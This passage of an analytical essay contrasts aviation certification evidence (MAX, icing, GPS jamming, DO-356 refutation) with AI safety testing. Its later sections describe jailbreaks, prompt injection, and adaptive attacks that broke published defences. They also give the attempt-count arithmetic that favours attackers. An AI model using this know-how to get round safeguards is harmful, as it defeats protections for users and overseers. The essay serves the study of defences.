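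A high-energy particle that passes through a microchip can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a single-event upset. According to *Single Event Upset*, an account from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, Airbus settled on this explanation after trying various scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruling out everything else. But there was no burst of solar protons that day. University of Surrey researchers, quoted in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), found only normal radiation for that altitude and called the solar explanation "somewhat puzzling". SIDC thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely.

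The NTSB has not endorsed either version. Its factual account, which the independent site NTSB Reports (2025) reproduces, records that Airbus identified a concern with the ELAC's software design as a possible contributing factor. It does not mention radiation. The investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*

Daniels, who helped write aviation's main software standard, finds the incident surprising because regulators have long published guidance on such upsets. When he worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, the team kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the damage and restore the value from another. He suspects that L104 added a function that lacked this kind of protection and that the other computer did not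 cross-check, though he calls any account of the cause a guess.

If he is right, nobody was wrong about nature. The radiation was ordinary, engineers knew about the hazard, and the older software handled it. A design change had removed a protection against a condition the fleet encountered every day. The fix took about a month and restored the older design, without a new certification rule.

### One sensor and an imagined pilot

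The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave false readings after take-off and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

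In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it within seconds. If they respond too slowly, the same movement is catastrophic. The rules let a single fault cause a major failure condition but not a catastrophic one, so whether MCAS could rely on one sensor depended on how quickly Boeing assumed pilots would react.

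Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator. As with the Comet, the measurements were correct, but the test conditions differed from those in service. The NTSB found in 2019 that the tests had reproduced the tail's movement but not the false sensor reading that would have caused it. The test pilots therefore didn't experience the shaking control column or the conflicting speed and height warnings that the crews faced in both accidents.

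After the first crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 fatal accidents could occur over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and told crews to follow the existing procedure. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. In December 2020, Congress passed a certification law that led to the FAA's later guidance on documenting pilots' response times.

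### Why airliners became reliable anyway

John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues that tests never fully represent the conditions aircraft meet in service. In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007) he examined bird-strike tests, in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The engineers choose the number and weight of the birds, their speed and where they hit. Each choice involves a judgement about which differences between the test and a real bird strike matter. Engineers could check that judgement with another test, but they would have to judge whether that test was representative too.

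Downer's paper *737-Cabriolet* (2011) applies the point to a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight, when part of the cabin roof of a Boeing 737 tore off and a flight attendant died. Boeing had put a section of fuselage through 150,000 pressurisations. The Aloha aircraft had made just under 90,000 flights, but its glued joints had come apart and corroded over many years in salty air. Downer concludes that some accidents happen because a reasonable belief turns out to be false, and that nobody can identify all such beliefs in advance. In 1998 the FAA began explicitly requiring a full-scale fatigue test for new designs, but an accelerated test still can't reproduce the effects of twenty years in sea air.

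In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer asks how airliners could become so reliable if tests and calculations can't prove that they are. He answers that manufacturers changed their designs slowly, flew many similar aircraft for a very long time, and learned from investigations of what went wrong. Each generation of aircraft kept the corrections made to the previous one. He thinks people credit formal assessment for reliability that comes mostly from this history.

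Some faults appear only after a great deal of flying. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently and injured over 100 people after two false readings about 1.2 seconds apart led its computers to respond as if the plane were about to stall. Astronomy cites an Australian government report that this was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours with that software. A laboratory running ten copies of the system continuously would need about 320 years to accumulate as many hours. Astronomy reports that a particle may have started the fault, but SIDC says the Australian investigators judged this extremely unlikely.

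Some engineers hold a similar view to Downer's. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues credit much of aviation's success to lessons from experience, and warn that too much novelty can undermine it. McCormick is retired from a certification company and his co-authors work at NASA. They describe an airliner whose four nominally independent generator control devices sat close together beneath a galley. The galley sink overflowed and ruined all four. An analyst would have missed this risk by multiplying the four failure probabilities, but someone who remembered the incident would ask what was above the devices.

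The Comet fits Downer's account well, since it combined jet engines and high-altitude flight when nobody had long experience of either in an airliner. The 737 MAX fits it less well. The original 737 first flew in 1967, and each version reused much of the previous one, yet a change that looked small made the MAX dangerous. Slow change protects passengers only if engineers can tell which small changes invalidate old experience. Experience also has to reach someone who will act on it, which did not happen with the early ATR incidents.

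Another difficulty with giving experience most of the credit is that no manufacturer has built up decades of airline service without certification, so the record can't show how airliners would have fared without the tests. Service experience also led investigators to better tests. Once they suspected the Comet's cabin, they reproduced the failure in the Farnborough tank within months. Downer's argument seems strongest against treating tests as proof that nothing is missing, and weaker against using them to examine a suspected fault.

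Bloomfield and Rushby trace the accidents of modern aircraft to failures of validation, and none to failures of verification. They note that the industry verifies its systems with fairly elementary methods, mainly code review, automated checks of source code, and testing, which are slow and expensive. A validation failure may involve a wrong definition of the environment or wider failures in organisations.

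Roselawn and Air France 447 largely support their claim. In both accidents, equipment met a rule that described different cloud conditions from those the aircraft encountered, so checking against the rule could not have revealed the error. The MAX is their own example. The JetBlue incident could go either way. If the requirements for L104 demanded protection from flipped bits and the programmers left it out, verification missed a fault. That would not strictly be a counterexample, because the claim is about accidents and the NTSB classes this event as an incident, but it would show that verification can let a dangerous fault into thousands of aircraft. If nobody wrote that requirement for the new function, the fault lies in validation. The claim also succeeds partly because it is broad, since almost any failure of a machine that meets its specification can count as a failure of validation.

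### Errors that stayed corrected

One can still defend aviation's evidence after these errors. They were correctable because nature does not change in response to a correction. The drops over Indiana did not grow larger when ATR widened its de-icing boots, and ice crystals did not start entering the replacement probes in a new way. Engineers can also use their measurements of freezing drizzle for the next aircraft, so a lesson that took twenty years to become a rule can stay useful for much longer than that.

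The physical parts of these cases support this. Appendix O describes the same drizzle that fell on the ATR, and the fatigue that split the Comet still follows the pattern that engineers measured afterwards. But the reply does not show how quickly anyone will make the correction. In the two icing cases, there were warnings before the fatal flight, and the general rule came decades after the NTSB first asked for a review.

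The weather itself can also change. Clear-air turbulence, which occurs away from storms and does not show on ordinary weather radar, arises where wind speed changes sharply with height. A warming climate is expected to strengthen these changes at cruising altitudes. Prosser and colleagues at the University of Reading (2023) calculated from reconstructed weather data that severe clear-air turbulence at a typical point over the North Atlantic rose from 17.7 hours in 1979 to 27.4 in 2020, an increase of 55%. If limit gusts had become more frequent by the same proportion, a combined probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would become about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. This would miss the target, but by far less than the hundredfold error that an overlooked link between gust and failure can cause. The increase also took four decades, which gives meteorologists time to update the records, and it was not directed at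 the weak point of any aircraft.

People do respond to corrections. Part of the protection after Roselawn was a procedure that told crews to recognise severe icing and leave it. ATR 72s crashed in severe icing off Taiwan in 2002 and in Cuba in 2010, and investigators criticised how both crews had handled it. Better equipment might even encourage some crews to stay in ice longer. Manufacturers also have their own interests. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for the MAX, and in 2021 it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

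Engineers also have to check that each new design keeps the old corrections. Cosmic rays were the same before and after L104, and aviation had known for years how to protect software from them, but if Airbus's diagnosis is right, L104 lost some of that protection. Because nature is stable, engineers can keep using a old correction once they have checked that the new design includes it. That check would not be enough against a person jamming navigation signals, who can study the improved receiver and change the signal.

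## What becomes of the evidence when an attacker chooses the conditions?

Engineers who calculate how safe an airliner's systems are must account for external events, which the FAA defines as occurrences that originate outside the aeroplane, such as gusts, lightning, bird strikes and the condition of navigation services. But the term "does not cover sabotage or other similar intentional acts". The calculation therefore includes the loss of a satellite signal when a transmitter breaks, but not when somebody jams the signal on purpose.

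The exclusion matters because engineers multiply probabilities to meet the one-in-a-billion target. Write F for the failure of a part and E for the outside condition that would make this failure catastrophic. The chance of both is

P(F and E) = P(F) × P(E given F).

A gust is no more likely when a part has failed, so engineers can replace P(E given F), the probability of a gust given the failure, with P(E), the ordinary frequency of gusts. They can't do this for a condition whose timing an attacker chooses.

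Suppose that in a one-hour flight an airliner's backup navigation fails with probability 10⁻⁴, the satellite signal disappears by chance with probability 10⁻⁵, and losing both would be catastrophic. If the two are independent, the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁹, which just meets the target. Now suppose that somebody jams the signal whenever the backup is down. The probability of losing the signal when the backup has failed, P(E given F), becomes 1, and the combined probability rises to 10⁻⁴, although the equipment is as reliable as before. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would expect one such event in about 330 years without the jamming and 300 a year with it.

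The attacker does not have to be this well informed. An attacker who noticed just one in 100,000 backup failures, and jammed the signal each time, would double the risk. Someone who leaves a jammer on permanently needs no information, since every aircraft in range then depends on its backup. If 1% of the fleet's flying took place in such an area, the average probability would be about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target.

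Under FAA rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and any set of failures counts as a single failure if the applicant can't show they are independent. If the FAA applied this definition to deliberate acts, the failure of two backups that the same person could reach would count as one failure, and few designs would pass. This is probably part of why sabotage falls under other rules.

Engineers can estimate the frequency of gusts from records, but records of attacks depend on what past attackers wanted. Before September 2001 most hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, so US airlines trained their crews to cooperate. The hijackers on 11 September exploited that training. Later the same morning, passengers on a fourth aircraft learned what had happened to the others and fought back. Within about an hour, decades of hijacking records had become a poor guide to what hijackers would do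 and to how the people on board would respond.

### Doors, bombs and networks

Aviation has separate rules for deliberate harm. Section 25.795 of the US airworthiness rules covers physical attacks. The cockpit door must withstand an impact of 300 joules, roughly what an 80-kilogram person would deliver by jogging into it, and a pull of 250 pounds on the handle. It must also stop bullets from small arms. On larger airliners, designers must choose a place where the crew can put a suspected bomb so that it would do the least damage if it exploded. Where practicable, they must also keep redundant systems far enough apart that an explosion of a stated size anywhere in the fuselage cannot destroy them all.

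None of these requirements involves the probability of an attack. The applicant assumes the bad condition will occur, as with ordinary icing. The evidence then supports a limited conclusion, for instance that the door withstands a 300-joule impact, but doesn't show how often someone will hit it harder.

In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing 150 people. The captain could not break down the door because regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of September 2001. When people are the hazard, engineers have to consider who else could use a protection and what they could use it to do.

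Electronic attacks became a certification issue with the Boeing 787, whose systems were unusually well connected. The FAA's proposed rule *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) lists possible routes for an attack, including maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport networks and the internet. The agency found its existing rules, including the general rule on system failures, inadequate for these threats. It has therefore written special conditions for each new airliner and relevant design change, and issued 68 such conditions between 2013 and 2022.

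Applicants mostly follow three documents from RTCA, a US standards body. DO-326 sets out the process, DO-356 gives the methods, and DO-355 covers how to maintain the protections in service. An analyst first lists the systems worth attacking and every connection that leads to them. The analyst then works out what a successful attack would do to the aeroplane and rates the severity of that effect much as they would for an ordinary failure.

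The analyst then rates how difficult the attack would be, given the skill, equipment, inside knowledge and access it would take, whereas ordinary safety analysis would use a frequency. The worse the effect, the harder the attack must be before the risk is acceptable. Suppose mechanics load flight-control software from a laptop. An altered file could be catastrophic, so a password on the laptop would hardly be enough. The manufacturer might have the aircraft reject any file without a valid digital signature, which an attacker could forge only by obtaining a closely guarded key.

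DO-356 also calls for refutation, in which testers try to prove that a protection does not work. In the example, they might send the aircraft damaged files or look for a way to load software that skips the signature check. Refutation is the closest thing in aviation to red-teaming AI models, but it supports a weaker conclusion than a wing test. Testers who fail to break in do not know whether a better attack exists, whereas loading a wing to its limit applies the largest load engineers expect in service.

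The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added security requirements to its certification standards in July 2020. The FAA proposed a general rule, section 25.1319, in August 2024. It would require applicants to identify the risks from electronic attack, reduce them as far as safety requires, and tell airlines how to maintain the protections. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a blog that follows security regulation, reports that the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House for review by June 2026. The FAA was still issuing special conditions at that point, but the delay probably matters little for safety because the proposal mostly writes those conditions into the ordinary rules.

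In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Aviation Cybersecurity* that the special conditions and the proposed rule followed all the federal and industry practices GAO had identified as important. It also wrote that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, the electronic systems that control and monitor an aircraft.

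A long record without gusts would put an upper bound on their frequency, but the absence of attacks over the same period may only mean that nobody with the necessary skill has wanted to try.

### Blocked and false signals

FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* tells pilots about the two main ways of interfering with satellite navigation. Jamming uses a transmitter to prevent a receiver from picking up the satellites, while spoofing uses one to imitate them, so the receiver calculates a false position.

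Deliberate jamming fits badly into both sets of rules, because the guidance on system failures leaves out intentional acts and the proposed security rule leaves out electromagnetic jamming. It is less clear whether spoofing is left out too, since the FAA lists satellite navigation data among the possible ways into an aircraft. Engineers do have to plan for accidental signal loss, which narrows the gap, since an aircraft that can cope with accidental loss can usually cope with a jammer that has the same effect. But they may still badly misjudge how often the signal will be lost.

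Spoofing can be more dangerous than jamming because the crew may not notice it. Airliners use satellite positions to navigate, warn of high ground, report their position to other traffic and avoid runway overruns. A single false signal can cause errors in all of these functions at once, much as one overflowing galley sink ruined four generator controls.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported that cases of lost GPS signals rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. In the navigation example, such an increase would raise the combined probability from 10⁻⁹ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. This average understates the risk for some flights, because GPS interference is concentrated near conflicts, and an aircraft that crosses such an area may be almost certain to meet it.

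Regulators have mostly responded to GPS interference with information and procedures. Carey, in *FAA Releases Updated GPS Interference Guide*, reports that the FAA published an updated guide in March 2026. According to Autonomy Global's *Jamming and/or Spoofing*, the guide names the regions with the most interference and describes a 2022 event near Denver, where an unauthorised transmitter disrupted many aircraft. Faulty equipment and stray test signals can also disrupt GPS, so a crew who lose the signal may not know whether the interference was deliberate.

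The auditors returned to the subject in September 2026, in a report with the same main title. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) criticises the FAA for not completing its assessments of the risks from jamming and spoofing, and for having no defined way to detect all such threats as they happen. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* adds that seven of the eight systems reviewed had no formal risk assessment, and that the FAA can investigate incidents only after someone reports them. The auditors also found that the text messages pilots and controllers exchange are weakly protected, so an attacker could, for instance, send a crew a false message cancelling their clearance. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine recommendations.

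Signal interference can be neither an accident nor an attack, because people can cause it deliberately without meaning to harm the aircraft it affects. On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance crashed in New Mexico, killing all four people aboard, while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. The crew had reported losing GPS and asked controllers for headings, and a controller had asked the military to stop jamming. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, so the crash cannot yet be attributed to the jamming.

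### AI defences that passed fixed tests

Aviation already had evidence that worked for physical hazards when it began to address security. With AI models, attackers are part of ordinary use, because anyone with an account can choose the input. A model may also do harm without being prompted by an attacker, which is a separate problem.

In 2013 two research groups published early work on what are now called adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies them. An image classifier might label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after changes too small for a person to see. Many researchers proposed defences and reported good results, but others soon broke the defences. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and defeated six completely and a seventh in part.

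This history has repeated itself with language models. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has tried to prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Developers often test defences against both by replaying a fixed collection of old attacks. This shows whether the defence stops those attacks, but an adaptive attacker will look for a different one that it doesn't stop.

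*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences in this second way. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated methods that generated an attack, measured its success and adjusted the next one. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

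| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% |
| Further training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter that flags suspicious text | 4 | 71% against one, above 90% against the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 76% against one, or 95% if the attacker knew the design; above 80% against the other |

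The contrast is clearest where the same defence faced both fixed and adaptive attacks. Against a fixed set of prompt injections, two of the defences that added instructions let through as few as 1% of attacks, and one that relied on further training let through 2%. Adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded more than 95% of the time against all three. The fixed tests did measure resistance to those particular injections, but that resistance had almost no bearing on what a determined attacker could do.

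Some of the attackers' advantages may have been unrealistic. The automated attacks on the filters received each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might never see. The researchers also allowed a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken rather than how much computing that would take. But the human participants had only limited information and still succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. At least one person succeeded on every test in that subset, and for many harms one success is enough.

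Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the defences by these percentages, because each faced a different test. They still see some value in filters, which can stop careless or unskilled attackers. But they conclude that failing to break a defence in a test cannot prove that it is robust, and the same limit applies to refutation in DO-356.

A larger competition indicates roughly how many attempts an attack takes. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models acting as agents, which could use tools such as email, in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3.3%, led a model to break its rules. Andy Zou and colleagues reported that, despite this low success rate, most of the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Developers have since replaced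 many of these models, so the rates may not describe current ones.

### Why a low failure rate is weak comfort

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 0.1% of attempts against a chatbot succeed, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. At the 3.3% rate of the public competition, 100 attempts would give the attacker about a 97% chance. A program can make thousands of attempts in a day at little cost, unless the developer notices and blocks the account.

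By the 3/n rule, 10,000 refusals in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%, provided that the test prompts represent those in use. But if the rate were just below 0.03%, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whatever its size, a test without failures cannot rule out that an attacker who tries as often as the testers did will probably succeed. To show with the same confidence that an attacker who makes k attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 300 × k attempts without a failure, or three million for an attacker who makes 10,000.

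Real attempts are not independent, though, which can help the defender. Suppose that 0.1% of harmful requests always succeed and the rest never do. The average failure rate is again 0.1%, but someone who needs the answer to one particular request gains nothing by repeating it. In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues made 100 randomly varied attempts at each harmful request and got an answer to 41% of the requests from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of that year. With 10,000 attempts at each they got answers to 78%, so repetition helped. But if every request had been equally easy, 41% at 100 attempts would have implied practically 100% at 10,000, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

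An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt, so p can rise during the attack. Once an attacker finds a method that works, they can publish it, and the next one may need only one attempt.

An average rate is still useful for harms that happen by accident. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, a hospital can estimate how many patients will receive it, just as an airline can estimate how many aircraft will meet a severe gust.

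### What a defender can still claim

One reply is to prove that no attack within a stated bound can succeed, an approach called certified robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published a well-known method for images in 2019. A program adds random noise to an image, labels the result with a classifier, repeats this many thousands of times and takes the most common label. A slight change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share of copies given each label can't change much.

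Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. Then no change smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. Since the program can only estimate p by sampling, it uses a cautious estimate, and the guarantee holds with high probability.

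This resembles a design envelope, within which the guarantee holds even against an adaptive attacker, but the envelope is small. On a standard set of photographs, the method guaranteed a correct label for 49% of images against changes smaller than 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a typical image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. A sticker on the photographed object would change the image far more than that.

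A useful bound is even harder to find for language. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues guaranteed that a filter that catches a harmful request will still catch it after an attacker adds up to a fixed number of words or word fragments to the end. Their program removes the last fragment, then the last two, and so on, and has the filter check every shortened version, one of which must be the original request. But an attacker can reword the request instead, and nobody has a good measure of how far one sentence is from another with the same meaning.

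A more promising defense against prompt injection doesn't rely on the model to resist the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed a system in 2025 in which one model plans the task from the user's request alone, and ordinary software then controls which data may go where. A hidden instruction in an email can still corrupt a summary of it, but can't add a step to the plan. In a revised version of their paper, the system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. The FAA similarly requires critical aircraft systems to be isolated from the passengers' network. The design does little against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker.

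### Stating the attacker's budget

Where nobody can prove a bound, a developer can still say how much effort an attack is likely to take. Aviation does this too. In 2023 the FAA adopted a rule requiring newly built airliners to have a second barrier outside the cockpit that can hold back an intruder for at least five seconds while the cockpit door is open. The barrier doesn't have to be impenetrable, because five seconds gives the crew time to close the door.

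An attacker is limited by time, skill, computing power, number of attempts and knowledge of the defence. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts had broken the safeguards of every system they had tested, but that the effort varied widely. To find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, a method that works across a range of harmful requests, they needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Recording both models only as failures would hide this difference, though the second would probably stop many more people.

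Claims that a system withstood a given amount of attack effort can also mislead. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype set of filters for its Claude models, and 183 of them spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 the company put a revised version, which refused fewer harmless requests, online for about a week. 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours attacking it, and one found a universal jailbreak. The filters had changed between the two tests, so the results don't contradict each other. But nobody could have known from the first result how the next version would do, or what a different group of people would find.

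Attacks can also get easier over time. A task that takes an expert seven hours may take a program minutes once someone automates it, and once a method is published, others can reuse it without repeating the work of developing it. Nasr and colleagues contrast defences that a few days of computing would break with encryption, which would take an infeasible amount of computing to break. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses per second would take about 10¹⁹ years, so making computers a thousand times faster would hardly help. The same speedup would cut a seven-hour attack on a weaker defence to about 25 seconds.

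Anyone who uses such a claim in a safety argument also needs a premise about who the attackers are and what resources they have. Seven hours of expert work might deter a curious teenager but would be trivial for a government. This premise plays a similar role to a gust record, but somebody has to keep checking it.

### Repairing faster than attackers learn

The last reply is to accept that some attacks will succeed and to fix each weakness quickly. Aviation can be slow at this. According to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026), Canada's authority issued a directive in January 2025 about an unsafe condition on certain Bombardier aircraft. The FAA first sent its own directive to owners and operators, but did not adopt it as a final rule until February 2026. The rule requires locks on network connections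 to prevent unauthorised access. In contrast, a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change a filter for all users within hours.

The speed of repair greatly affects how much of the time a system is open to attack. Suppose attackers take 30 days to find a new method after each repair, and the developer needs two days to notice and block it. The system is then open to attack for two days in every 32, or about 6% of the time. If each repair took 13 months, it would be open about 93% of the time.

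There is some evidence that quick repairs work. Alwin Peng and colleagues showed in 2024 that a filter could learn from a single example of each type of jailbreak. Their best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15. But they tested it on attacks produced in advance, and such fixed tests had made the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke look stronger than they were. The repair probably stops people who copy a known method, but it may only briefly delay someone looking for a new one.

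Repair also depends on noticing the attack. Crews who lose a satellite signal have good reason to report it, but someone who has obtained instructions for a poison from a chatbot will not tell the developer, who must find that conversation among millions. Even a two-day repair comes too late for that case, because the user can keep a copy of the answer. A developer that has published the model itself, so that people can run it on their own computers, also can't force them to install the repair.

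## Is an AI model's capability a fixed quantity that a test can measure?

Attackers may get past a chatbot's safeguards, so its developer also needs to know how much harm the underlying model could do. If the model could not plan a bank break-in under any circumstances, a jailbreak that made it try would matter little. This is why developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities. A low score is reassuring only if the model would also score low when other people use it with different equipment.

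An AI model's capability is less fixed than the strength of a new wing. The model itself is a file of numbers that stays the same from one test to the next, but nobody can test the file alone. Evaluators have to add prompts, tools, computing power and sometimes further training to bring out what the model can do, a process known as elicitation.

### From a file of numbers to a score

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a simulated company network. They first write a prompt that sets the task, and its wording can affect how the model approaches it. They then connect tools through a harness, because a model without a command line can only describe the commands it would type.

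The harness also manages the model's memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long attack soon exceeds it. The harness may then delete the oldest text or have the model summarize it, a step engineers call compaction.

Next, the evaluators set a budget, usually in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They also choose whether to spend it on one long attempt or several short ones, and whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models resubmit answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and counted a run as successful if any answer was correct. Resubmitting raised the success rate by 9 percentage points without feedback, and by 25 when the models learned whether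 each answer was correct.

Evaluators can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small set of examples, for instance to stop it from refusing requests. Strictly speaking, this produces a new model, but it costs far less than the original training, so an attacker with a copy of the model could do the same.

A model's score also depends on what counts as success. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a restaurant for a dinner party from a folder of conflicting records. The models chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed, mostly because the answers did not name all the files that supported the choice. The official success rate was therefore 29%, but it would have been 98% if only the choice of restaurant had counted.

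### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

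These were its best scores on each harness, and they came from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the full comparison:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
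| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compacts the history when it gets long. At the maximum setting, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000.

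OpenAI had described the cause in July, when it investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support its diagnosis.

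Some comparisons between models also mixed scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a large improvement.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to what a model might do for a determined user, who would be unlikely to erase the model's memory.

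### When the harness matters less

A gap of 36 points is unusual. In February, METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests AI models, compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It found no significant difference for either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the preliminary result.

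Scores also vary when evaluators change nothing. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite ten identical runs of a programming test whose scores differed by up to 6 points, so they compared the effect of changing the harness with that of repeating the run unchanged. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome on 13% of 45 difficult programming tasks, and so did repeating the run with the same harness. Koc and colleagues likewise found that average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2% across five harnesses, but from 18.8% to 62.5% across twelve models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar pattern across many benchmarks, with the range of model effects 5.2 times the range of harness effects.

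Other comparisons show larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one programming benchmark with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard and found that the harness explained more of the variation in performance than the model did, once they accounted for price and benchmark. They call this a first pass, and most of the harnesses in their data were built for a single benchmark.

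These results may conflict less than they seem. Commercial harnesses probably share most of the features that matter, so swapping them has little effect. Large effects appear when a harness lacks something the task needs, as in ARC-AGI-3, or connects badly to the test. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to a benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who had seen only the 19.1% might have attributed the low score to the model.

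### More computing for the same attack

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested models' hacking ability with far larger computing budgets than usual. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, which would deter few criminals.

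AISI later expressed the effect as an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the estimated horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the lower limit. At that rate, new models would take about 13 months to produce the same sevenfold increase.

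The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI says the longest task in its suite is 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task the models attempted.

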